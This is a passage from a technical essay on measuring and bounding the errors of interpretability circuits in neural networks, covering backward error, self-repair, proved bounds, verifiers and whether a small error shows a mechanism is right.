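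Larger dictionaries reconstructed ordinary activations better, but their responses to changes were slightly less accurate in direction and noticeably less accurate in size. A smaller reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee a more accurate response to changes. Per-layer transcoders matched the original model's direction about as well as cross-layer transcoders and had a lower squared error after one layer, but in the largest models their errors grew slightly faster after several layers. Cross-layer features may have an advantage because they allow shorter paths through the model.

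The many interventions in *Circuit Tracing* that worked as its graphs predicted were easier tests, so they conflict less with these results than they seem to. They usually changed several related features at once, at the layer where the intervention had the largest effect, and success mainly meant that effects went in the expected direction. In a more systematic test on 20 prompts, the researchers ablated features one by one. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect on later features was 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later.

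### Why local backward errors do not simply combine

Unlike forward errors, backward errors in the input often do not follow a recursion. *BEAN* (Kellison, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the main obstacles to bounding backward errors automatically. Another obstacle, described in *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis*, is that an approximate program can produce an output that the exact program never produces, in which case no backward error exists.

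Both problems can occur in a network with only two layers. The first layer turns a number x into (x, 2x), and the second swaps the two entries to give (2x, x). At x = 1 the correct output is (2, 1). Suppose the first layer is exact but an approximation to the second outputs (2, 1.01).

The approximate second layer gives the output that the exact layer would give for hidden activations of (1.01, 2) instead of (1, 2), a change of less than half a per cent. But for the whole network, a first output of 2 requires x = 1 and a second output of 1.01 requires x = 1.01, so no input gives both. The backward error of the whole network is therefore undefined, even though each layer's is small.

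The conflict arises because both hidden activations depend on the same x. Bean, a programming language that bounds the backward error of programs written in it, prevents such conflicts by not allowing two parts of a program to assign backward error to the same variable. Kellison and colleagues show that combining the parts is then safe. In an ordinary neural network, every neuron in a layer receives the same inputs, so errors in different neurons will often require incompatible changes to those inputs.

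Even when a combined backward error exists, it may be much larger than the local errors. Suppose ten layers each pass on a single number, with local errors of 1% and the same sign. To attribute the final error to the input, we have to divide it by the amplification of all ten layers.

| Amplification factor | Forward error | Backward error in the input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5% | 4.5% / 0.8¹⁰ = 42% |
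| 1.2 | 26% | 26% / 1.2¹⁰ = 4.2% |

The network that damps errors has the smaller forward error but ten times the backward error. Changes to its input shrink greatly as they pass through the layers, so reproducing even a small output error requires a large input change.

If the weights may change instead, the local backward errors do combine. Beuzeville and colleagues prove this by substitution. Suppose that the computed output of the first layer is exactly right for slightly different weights, and the same is true of the second layer given that output:

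ẑ = φ₁((A + ΔA)x) and ŷ = φ₂((B + ΔB)ẑ).

Putting the first equation into the second gives

ŷ = φ₂((B + ΔB) φ₁((A + ΔA)x)),

so the final output is exactly right for a network with both changes. Nothing has to pass back through an earlier layer, and the largest relative change to any weight is no larger than it was in the separate layers. This is consistent with Bean's rule, because the layers have no weights in common.

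For rounding errors, the size of the change depends on a layer's width but not on the number of layers. In a layer with n inputs, each weight changes by at most about

(n + c/κ) u,

where u is the unit roundoff, c reflects the accuracy of the activation function, and κ is that function's condition number. If the rounding errors in the weighted sums behave like independent random numbers with mean zero, a multiple of √n replaces n. If the weights also average zero, as they roughly do in several trained image models, a constant of about 2.5 can replace it. The second term can still be large, for example where tanh is almost flat and κ is close to zero.

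Depth still matters for the output, because we have to multiply the backward error by the condition number of the whole network to bound the forward error.

The same substitution works for a replacement model. On a single activation vector, we can use the formula of Rigal and Gaches to treat each transcoder's error as a change to the weights of the layer it replaces. Each layer has its own weights, so the changes to different layers don't conflict. But a transformer layer applies the same weights at every token, and the changes required at different tokens may be incompatible.

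### Layers that compensate for one another

Later layers sometimes cancel an error that an earlier one introduced. Researchers call this self-repair when later components make up for an ablated one.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, and found that another attention layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers reduce the score of the most likely token. Most ablations affected only a few later layers. The models were trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, so the compensation did not come from training with units missing.

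Even a fixed counterbalance of this kind reduces the effect of an ablation. Suppose that a late MLP cancels half of the logit that reaches it. If one head contributes 3 and everything else contributes 5, the final logit is 8 − 4 = 4. Without the head, it is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. The ablation therefore lowers the logit by 1.5, only half of the head's direct contribution. In the recursion, the MLP's amplification factor in this direction is 0.5.

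*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair by comparing the actual change in the logit with the loss of the head's direct contribution, which gives 1.5 in this example. It ablates individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the model's training data. To avoid measuring noise, it uses only the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, including some in the last layer. No attention or MLP layers follow the last layer, so only the final normalisation can compensate for a head removed there. It can strengthen the remaining signals by dividing by a smaller number once the head's output is gone. The repair was imperfect, and ablating these heads still changed the logit by a small but noticeable amount.

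Researchers first noticed self-repair in the names task in GPT-2 small, where three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) ablated all three and measured how the contributions of later heads changed. Two heads that normally suppress copying accounted for 39% of the self-repair, because they had less copying to suppress and so lowered the correct name's score by less. Some "backup" heads also contributed, but by a different mechanism.

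A backup that switches on only when something is missing has no single amplification factor. Consider a network with a main component m, a backup b and an output y:

m = ReLU(x), b = 0.8 ReLU(x − m), y = m + b.

At x = 10 the main component supplies the whole output and the backup is silent.

| Ablated component | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Main | 8 | 2 |
| Backup | 10 | 0 |
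| Both | 0 | 10 |

Ablating the two components separately causes errors that add up to 2, but ablating them together causes an error of 10. Adding up direct contributions instead gives 10, which is right for a circuit that omits both components but five times too large for one that omits only the main component. A gradient would also predict an error of 10 for the main component alone, because it would miss the backup if the software treats the slope of ReLU as zero when its input is zero, as it usually does.

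A sum of measured layer errors can therefore be too large or too small. The recursion's upper bound remains valid if its amplification factors hold for changes as large as those the ablation causes, but those factors may make the bound too loose to be useful.

An ordinary circuit test avoids part of the problem by ablating everything outside the circuit at once. The omitted components are then held fixed and can't compensate for one another, so the test measures their joint error. Components inside the circuit can still compensate for the omitted ones. In the small network, a circuit containing only the backup recovers 80% of the output, although the backup does nothing when the network is intact.

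Ablating components in groups can reveal these interactions. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how language models recover from corrupted inputs, disables random groups of four, six or all eight heads in a layer by making each head attend equally to every token so far. Comparing a group's effect with the sum of its members' separate effects measures how much they compensate for one another. For the main component and its backup, the difference is 10 − 2 = 8. Checking every pair among 100 components would take 4,950 ablations and could still miss a third component that compensates only when two others are ablated.

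## Error bounds that are proved

Trying more prompts or ablating more groups of components can reveal errors that earlier tests missed, but it can't rule out a larger one. A proof that covers every input in a stated region can rule out larger errors within that region.

In the two-neuron network, the circuit that omits h₂ has an error of 0.25h₂, which is 0.25(x₁ − x₂) when x₁ is larger than x₂ and zero otherwise. The larger of the two errors measured so far is 1.25, at B. If both inputs lie between −3 and 3, then x₁ − x₂ is at most 6, so the error is at most 1.5. It reaches 1.5 at (3, −3). A search for bad inputs, like the one by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, might have found that point but could not have shown that it has the largest error, because a search tests only finitely many inputs.

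The proof is short because we know exactly what the circuit omits and how that part behaves. In a larger network, researchers have to find a similar structure or get a computer to check the whole region.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of K whole numbers, a task called Max-of-K. In the main experiment, K was four and the numbers ran from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of sequences.

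The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. In the sequence 40, 37, 37, 37, the largest number gets about 93% of the attention, but in 40, 39, 39, 39 it gets only 53%. Copying is unreliable for the lowest seven or so numbers, but only about one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of these.

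The first part of a proof is a general argument that a certain calculation on a model's weights never overestimates the model's accuracy. The second part is a record of that calculation for a particular model. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The simplest calculation is to run the model on all 64⁴ sequences, nearly 17 million. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the model. Shorter proofs use the explanation to skip cases, and assume the most harmful possible value for anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation". Li and Janson's optimal ablation instead uses the constant that does the least harm.

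One proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the model is right on all the versions of a sequence simplified in this way, a property of softmax guarantees that it is right on the sequence itself. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. Even shorter proofs find the worst case for each part of the model separately.

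| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with cheaper bounds on attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The averaging trick addresses a common source of slack, which is minimizing related terms separately. Suppose two terms depend on the same token, and one is k and the other −k, where k ranges from 0 to 10. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives 0 − 10 = −10, because the two minimums occur at different tokens. Moving the average of one term into the other before taking the minimum removes this problem. On this task, the trick doubles the accuracy that the proof can guarantee.

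The last proof in the table has a much weaker bound but is hardly any shorter. Gross and colleagues could not find a shorter way to check the copying step, so shortening the other steps has a limited effect on the proof's total length.

More accurate explanations also gave tighter proofs of the same length. Several proofs assume that a single pattern makes up nearly all of the attention scores. In one family of these proofs, differences in the accuracy of this assumption accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness between models. The tightness of a bound can therefore serve as a rough measure of an explanation's quality.

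The approach works well on longer sequences. On the task of finding the largest of 20 numbers, the cubic proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average and took less than two minutes. Checking every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took.

The general argument still has one gap, because it is about real numbers and the computer calculates in floating-point arithmetic. Gross and colleagues leave the rounding error for future work and expect existing methods to handle it.

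### Compounding structureless errors

Gross and colleagues identify "compounding structureless errors" as the main obstacle. The model's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. They take the main patterns out of each matrix, and what remains looks like noise. The proof must then bound how much the product of these remainders can raise one number's attention score relative to another's.

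In the main example model, the true figure for the noise is under 1.85. Raising a number by one raises its score by about 7 on the same scale, so the noise is fairly harmless. But multiplying out all four matrices would make the proof longer, and the methods that need less computation give much larger bounds.

| Method | Bound on the noise |
|---|---|
| True value | 1.85 |
| Largest stretching factor of the whole product | 10.7 |
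| Largest stretching factors of the four matrices, multiplied | 43 |
| Bound on differences within rows, applied one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Square roots of the sums of squared entries, multiplied | 2,732 |

A bound of 43 allows for noise that outweighs a difference of six between two numbers. A bound of 2,732 allows for noise that outweighs a difference of about 390, although the numbers only go up to 63. The best shortcut gave a bound of 5.7, but it required multiplying some of the matrices together. Replacing a shortcut of that kind with the one-matrix-at-a-time method reduced the proved accuracy from 64% to 29%.

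Bounds from the layer recursion grow too fast for the same reason, since they assume every step magnifies the error as much as it can. Here, four matrices in a single layer are enough to make the bound too large. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates for typical cases, which would no longer guarantee a bound.

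### A layer that approximates an integral

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) is the closest published case of numerical error accounting for a circuit. It studies a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. The transformer has fixed attention and an MLP with 512 neurons.

Ziqian Zhong and co-authors had already explained most of this network. The network represents the numbers a and b as points on a circle at angles ka and kb, for a few frequencies k. Averaging the two points gives a point at angle k(a + b)/2, and the MLP then doubles this angle to get k(a + b). Zhong and co-authors confirmed the doubling by running the network on every input, but did not explain how the neurons do it.

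Yip and colleagues found that nearly every neuron works mainly at one frequency. Leaving aside a factor that all neurons at that frequency share, neuron i computes

ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)],

where φᵢ is its phase. It adds to the score of each possible answer c in proportion to cos(kc + 2φᵢ), so its output phase is twice its input phase. Together, the neurons at one frequency compute

Σ wᵢ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)] cos(kc + 2φᵢ).

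The phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle. The sum therefore resembles the area of a row of rectangles under a curve, with wᵢ as the width of each rectangle. With infinitely many neurons it would become an integral with an exact value:

∫₋π^π ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)).

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Estimating an integral from a weighted sum of a function's values is called quadrature, and a small example shows that this integral can be estimated with few neurons. When c is correct, the exact value is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons, with one at the peak of the cosine, give 0.785, and sixteen give 0.693.

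To bound the error, Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 part integrates to zero, so they work with the absolute value. The resulting curve h never has a slope steeper than 2. At a distance d from the point where a neuron samples the curve, the top of its rectangle is therefore at most 2d from the curve. If rectangle i runs from vᵢ₋₁ to vᵢ, adding up these gaps gives

quadrature error ≤ 2 Σ ∫ |φ − φᵢ| dφ, with each integral running from vᵢ₋₁ to vᵢ.

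A second term, Σ wᵢ|ψᵢ − 2φᵢ|, accounts for output phases ψᵢ that are not exactly double the input phases φᵢ. Neither term contains a, b or c, so one pass over the neurons bounds the error for all 205,379 combinations of two inputs and a possible answer, without running the network on any of them.

| Frequency (multiples of 2π/59) | Measured error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
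| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

These are percentages of the integral's average size. Claiming that this part of the layer outputs nothing would give an error of 100%, so the bounds show that the explanation is informative. But the bounds are roughly 11 to 16 times as large as the measured errors.

The method loses most of its precision because it adds up gaps without their signs. Where the curve slopes, a rectangle is too high on one side of its sampling point and too low on the other, and the two gaps largely cancel. The uneven spacing of the phases also weakens the bound. At frequency 12, phases that are not exactly doubled account for about 16 of the 70 percentage points. Perfectly even spacing would reduce the other 54 to 20 at most. Yip and colleagues would like to include the cancellation between crowded and sparse stretches of the curve, but don't know how to calculate it efficiently.

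Their argument also works as a backward error analysis, although they do not present it as one. The tops of the rectangles form a staircase, and the neurons' sum is the exact integral of that staircase. The total area between the staircase and the true curve is a backward error in the function being integrated, and the quadrature bound is an upper limit on this area. Integration can't magnify this error, so the forward error is no larger than the backward error. The exact problem comes from the explanation and the approximate answer comes from the network, which reverses their usual roles.

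The bound covers only part of the calculation, so it does not prove that the network adds correctly. In Zhong and co-authors' algorithm, each frequency's contribution is also multiplied by |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, the factor left aside above. With this factor, the formula explains 99% of the variance in the scores from the absolute-value part of ReLU but only 86% of the variance in the full scores. Without it, a formula explains 98% of the variance in the full scores. Yip and colleagues traced the difference mainly to a weaker second frequency in each neuron, usually twice the main one. This second frequency contributes to the correct answer when the factor is close to zero and the main signal almost disappears. Dropping it is a truncation error that makes the network seem to follow a different algorithm from the one that best fits its scores. A complete bound would have to include the second frequency,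 the x/2 part, the biases and the connection that bypasses the MLP.

The integral also described other trained networks. Yip and colleagues trained 151 models, and in 100 of them every neuron's main input and output frequencies matched. Those 100 models used 358 frequencies in total. For 82% of these frequencies, every measured error was small, and the median proved bound on the quadrature error was 47% of the integral's average size.

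### Checking a circuit near chosen inputs

Proofs of this kind require someone to understand the network first, but a neural network verifier needs only the weights, a region of inputs and a forbidden kind of output. The verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input in the region produces such an output, or to find an input that does.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply a verifier to circuits. They place the full network and a copy of the circuit side by side, feed both the same input, and treat the pair as one larger network. The forbidden output is a difference between the two that exceeds a tolerance δ. If the verifier succeeds, then

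|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ

for every input z within a given distance of the chosen examples. For the two-neuron circuit, suppose each input may differ from B by up to 0.5. The error then ranges from 1 to 1.5, so a tolerance of 1.25 passes at B itself but fails for the region.

The search for a circuit starts from the whole network and removes components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the circuit still passes. It was compared with a version that used ordinary tests on the examples. Both versions set omitted components to zero, and each circuit had to match the network on three images.

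| Network | Ordinary circuits that held for the region | Ordinary size | Proved size | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing (8 filters) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 min |
| Handwritten digits (31 neurons) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Traffic signs (48 filters) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 min |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (72 filters) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 min |

More than half of the ordinary circuits failed on inputs close to images on which they had passed. Proved circuits were only slightly larger but took much longer to find than ordinary ones, which took less than a third of a second on average.

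The guarantees are fairly narrow. For digit images, they covered changes of at most 0.01 per pixel, and the circuit's score for the correct digit could still differ from the network's by 2, enough to change that digit's odds against another digit about sevenfold. When Hadad and colleagues allowed pixel changes of 0.05, the average circuit grew to 29 of the network's 31 neurons, so it no longer simplified the network much.

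They also prove a guarantee about ablation. They let the omitted activations take any values that inputs from a region could produce, rather than fixing them at zero or their average, and require the circuit to stay within the tolerance throughout. Only 33–63% of circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this standard. The CIFAR-10 circuits guaranteed to meet it kept 66 of the 72 filters and took an average of 90 minutes to find.

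Combining the two guarantees also makes circuit size easier to interpret. Wu and colleagues found that adding edges could make a circuit much worse on a particular sentence. This can't happen if the circuit has already passed for every combination of values the omitted components might take, because restoring a component gives it one of those values. Under that condition, removing components one at a time until no single one can be removed leaves a circuit from which no group can be removed either. Without that condition, two remaining components might cancel each other, so that removing either one breaks the match but removing both does not. Even when the condition holds, a smaller circuit may exist elsewhere in the network. Hadad and colleagues give a slower method that can find the smallest circuit or set a lower limit on its size.

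A verifier could also give a lower bound on backward error, although Hadad and colleagues do not use it for this. Searching for the nearest matching input gives only an upper bound, but if a verifier proves that no input within distance r reproduces the circuit's output, the backward error must be greater than r. In the two-neuron network, the slope never exceeds 2.85, which proves that no input closer to A than the match found earlier would give the circuit's output.

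### Certifying the search for a circuit

*Certified Circuits* instead guarantees that the search would choose the same components if a few of the examples changed. The method makes many smaller datasets by deleting each example with probability p, and runs an existing circuit-finding algorithm on each dataset. It includes a component in the circuit if the algorithm selects it in more than a fraction τ of the runs, and excludes it if the algorithm rejects it that often. Otherwise the method abstains, which in practice also leaves the component out.

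The guarantee covers up to

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

additions, deletions or replacements of examples, rounded down. The formula follows from a simple argument. Suppose someone changes five examples, and p is 0.9. All five disappear from a smaller dataset with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, and then the algorithm can't tell that anything has changed. Changing the examples can therefore affect at most 41% of the runs. A component selected in more than 95% of runs would still be selected in more than 54%, which is a majority. The method estimates these percentages from a limited number of runs, so the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence.

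The method doesn't require a verifier, so it works on much larger networks, but it has to run the search many times. The experiments used the image classifiers ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16, as well as GPT-2 small on the names and greater-than tasks. On unfamiliar kinds of images, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons. In GPT-2 small, they needed up to 80% fewer edges for the same or better accuracy.

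Stability alone does not make a circuit accurate. An algorithm that returned the same arbitrary circuit for every dataset would be perfectly stable. The accuracy figures come from ordinary tests, and the certificate does not measure how closely the circuit matches the network on any input. The certificate is closer to a condition number for the search, since it limits how much a small change in the examples can affect the result.

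### Axioms for explanations

Palumbo and co-authors (2025) set out axioms that an explanation should approximately satisfy. Hadad and colleagues note that this work draws on abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that replaces a program's exact values with simpler descriptions. The axioms require an explanation to match the network step by step, as well as in its final output.

In terms of the layer recursion, checking each step separately measures the local errors, while checking all steps up to a given layer measures the accumulated error. Such a standard would also rule out some misleading backward errors, like the one at A, where the nearest matching input gives the circuit's output but not its hidden activations. The axioms specify what to compare but do not supply a bound, and checking them on sampled inputs still produces only measurements.

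### How far the proofs reach

None of these methods has produced a useful proved error bound for a circuit in a large language model. Gross and colleagues studied one-layer models with no MLP, and Yip and colleagues studied a one-layer model that does a single arithmetic task. The largest network in Hadad and colleagues' experiments has 72 filters, whereas the largest transcoder dictionary for the 18-layer model in *Circuit Tracing* has 10 million features. The guarantee in *Certified Circuits* applies to GPT-2 small only because it doesn't depend on what the network computes.

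The three approaches face different obstacles. Yip and colleagues describe theirs as highly labour-intensive and think it needs automated tools to be practical. Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether proofs based on explanations can scale, and think the answer depends largely on whether researchers can understand large models well enough. The method of Hadad and colleagues requires less understanding but more computation, because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard and the time required can grow exponentially with network size. Even on their small networks, between 1% and 5% of the final robustness checks in the main comparison timed out. They expect their method to reach larger models as verifiers improve, and suggest statistical guarantees as another direction.

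## Whether a small error shows that the mechanism is right

Even a proved bound on a circuit's error only limits how far its output can be from the network's. Researchers usually want to claim more, namely that the network produces its output in the way the circuit describes. Backward error seems to offer support for this, because it turns an approximate explanation of one network into an exact explanation of another. The argument would run as follows:

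1. The circuit has a small backward error, so a nearby network gives exactly the circuit's outputs.
2. The nearby network works the way the circuit describes.
3. Networks with similar weights have similar mechanisms.
4. No rival explanation fits equally well.
5. The circuit is therefore close enough to the real network's mechanism.

Fillion and Moir make a similar argument about idealised models, but theirs requires only that neighbouring models agree about behaviour. An argument about mechanisms requires three further premises, each of which can be false.

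### Similar weights, different mechanisms

A nearby network can match the circuit's output without working like the circuit. When we matched the two-neuron circuit on input A alone, the nearest network still used the neuron that the circuit omits, with 80% of its original weight. Matching on more inputs or using a structured backward error can fix this.

It is harder to defend the premise that similar weights mean similar mechanisms. Suppose that a network has two routes to an answer, r₁ and r₂, and a gate g that chooses between them:

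y = g r₁ + (1 − g) r₂, where g = 1 / (1 + e^(−1000b)).

If b = 0.01, the gate is 0.99995 and almost all of the output comes from the first route. If b = −0.01, almost all of it comes from the second. Changing one parameter by 0.02 therefore swaps the mechanism, but the output stays the same if both routes give the right answer on every test input.

In the terms of numerical analysis, the output is well conditioned but the mechanism is not. We could look for this by computing condition numbers for the internal activations as well as the output. But the gate is nearly flat at b = 0.01, so we would have to check the whole distance between the two networks, as on an activation plateau.

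### How many explanations fit one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tests whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation meets the usual standards. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is so small that the researchers could run every possible circuit on its own, with everything else deleted. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time.

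They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. One neuron can have several readings. For example, take h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) from the two-neuron network. Its activations on the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only values above 1.5.

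Every reading of a circuit has the same forward and backward error, because the circuit is the same, so neither measure can help us choose between readings. The 85 circuits, by contrast, all give the right answer, but their raw outputs may differ, so a finer measure of error could distinguish some of them.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. They tried two of the 56 XOR formulas they had counted and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

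As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

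Preferring the smallest circuit did not leave a single explanation in these experiments. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, discuss a case from published research, in which two teams gave mutually inconsistent explanations of the same model. They recommend choosing between explanations mainly by simplicity, by success on new data, and by how hard the explanation is to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit would increase

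log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E.

A circuit with a long list of exceptions would do badly on this test because each exception adds complexity but improves the fit on only a few inputs.

It may not always matter that several explanations fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* gives the example of classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict a network's behaviour could use any circuit that predicts it well, but removing a behaviour by deleting the components responsible requires knowing which components those are.

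### Different circuits, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the June 2026 paper by Bayat Makou and colleagues, suggests that many circuits may be less of a problem than they seem. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, such as predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The prompts used four groups of tokens, from rare to common in the training data, and a fifth set that mixed the groups. With three datasets for each of these five conditions, they extracted 75 circuits across the models.

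The circuits looked quite different. The average overlap (Jaccard index) between circuits from different groups was 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. Circuits from the same group overlapped by only 0.01–0.03 more. A researcher who compared one circuit for rare tokens with one for common tokens might easily conclude that the model copies the two kinds of token by different mechanisms.

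To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found for only one group. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own group and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other groups was 81–97% of the gain on the connections' own group. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that those shared by all five lacked.

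The shared core also contained most of the attention heads in a well-known copying mechanism. In this mechanism, one head records which token came before each position, and a later "induction head" uses that record to find what followed the same sequence last time.

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have found one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall an answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Seven models learned both rules, and ablations showed that six of them used different groups of components for each rule. In those six, the circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

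The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because both found many circuits that fit. The XOR study counts two explanations as incompatible if they place the computation in different parts of the network, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues ask whether the circuits do the same thing. On the copying task, the circuits did, so a small error was better evidence for the general mechanism than for any particular list of connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit at least three times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

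The evidence comes from one family of models and mainly from one task, although a smaller test on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. It does not cover differences between token positions or between features inside a component. The result also does not help choose among the hundreds of interpretations that a single circuit can have.

### Does the circuit make the same mistakes?

A circuit can do a task well without doing it the way the network does. The network's mistakes help to detect such a circuit, because it will give the right answer where the network gives a wrong one. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested this by measuring how often a circuit gives the same answer as the network. They calculated the share separately for prompts the network gets right (agreement on correct answers) and prompts it gets wrong (agreement on errors).

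The table shows results under mean ablation for the names task in GPT-2 small and for the docstring task in a four-layer transformer. Faithfulness is the normalised score f, whose ideal value is 1.

| Task and circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement on correct answers | Agreement on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, hand-made | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Names, edges removed one at a time | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
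| Names, edges ranked by gradients | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Names, edges chosen by training a mask | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Docstring, hand-made | 1.02 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstring, edges ranked by gradients | 0.65 | 65.6% | 69.4% |

GPT-2 small got only 884 of 100,000 names prompts wrong, so the hand-made circuit still agrees with it on about 98.8% of all prompts. The model's errors that the circuit fails to reproduce would hardly affect an overall score. The last docstring circuit has the lowest faithfulness in the table but reproduces the largest share of errors.

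Some of the gap may come from sensitivity, because a network's wrong answers are often near ties, which even a small forward error can reverse. Zhang and colleagues allowed for this by comparing right and wrong answers that the network had chosen by similar margins. On one set of science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B agreed with 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. Among correct answers with margins similar to those of the errors, agreement was 46.7%, so near ties could account for the whole gap. In the names task, however, a gap remained after matching margins for every circuit and type of ablation in the main comparison.

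The attention heads that Zhang and colleagues restored to the hand-made circuit suggest what it had lacked. With these heads, the circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed. It reproduced 75% of the errors with the chosen heads, but never more than 41% with random additions of a similar kind.

Many of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence, which affected the heads that normally stop the model from repeating the subject's name. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information from the object, such as "bone", with information from "snack", the circuit switched to the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. This fits uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's suspicion that romantic objects activate parts of the network outside the circuit.

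Zhang and colleagues call reproducing errors a necessary but not sufficient test. In the names task, for example, the only possible wrong answer is the repeated name, so a circuit can reproduce more errors simply by being biased towards that name, without containing the computation that caused them.

### Predicting the effects of interventions

Causal abstraction sets a higher standard, requiring an explanation to predict what the network does both on ordinary inputs and when someone changes its internal activations. *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (Geiger, Potts and Icard, 2023) develops the theory for neural networks. The usual test is an interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input but sets some activations to the values they have on another.

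Their example is a network that receives two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the output is "false". We then replace the activations thought to represent the second result with their values from an input whose second pair matches. If the explanation is right, the output should change to "true", even though the input is the same.

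Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the two inputs in each test are identical, it reduces to ordinary accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues also used interchange interventions, swapping late activations between prompts with rare and common tokens. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time, and swaps between the rare and common groups worked about as well as swaps within each group.

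Geiger and colleagues also define a more general score, which amounts to a forward error over interventions. To compute it, we intervene on the network, translate the resulting state into the explanation's variables, and measure how far this is from the state the explanation predicts. The score can be the average of these distances over interventions, while an earlier version by Beckers and co-authors takes the largest distance.

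No published method appears to define the matching backward error, but it follows from the ordinary definition once we add interventions to the list of conditions:

min { ‖Δ‖ : the changed network matches the circuit on every chosen input and under every chosen intervention },

where Δ is a change to the inputs or to the weights. In the two-neuron network, the circuit that omits h₂ implies that changing h₂ has no effect. Suppose we run the network on A but set h₂ to 5, its value on B. The network's output rises from 8.5 to 9.25, while the circuit's stays at 8.

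If the output weights may change by (a, b), matching the circuit with and without this intervention requires

4a + 2b = −0.5 and 4a + 5b = −1.25.

The only solution is a = 0 and b = −0.25, which is the deletion that defines the circuit. One input and one intervention therefore determine a and b, as two inputs would.

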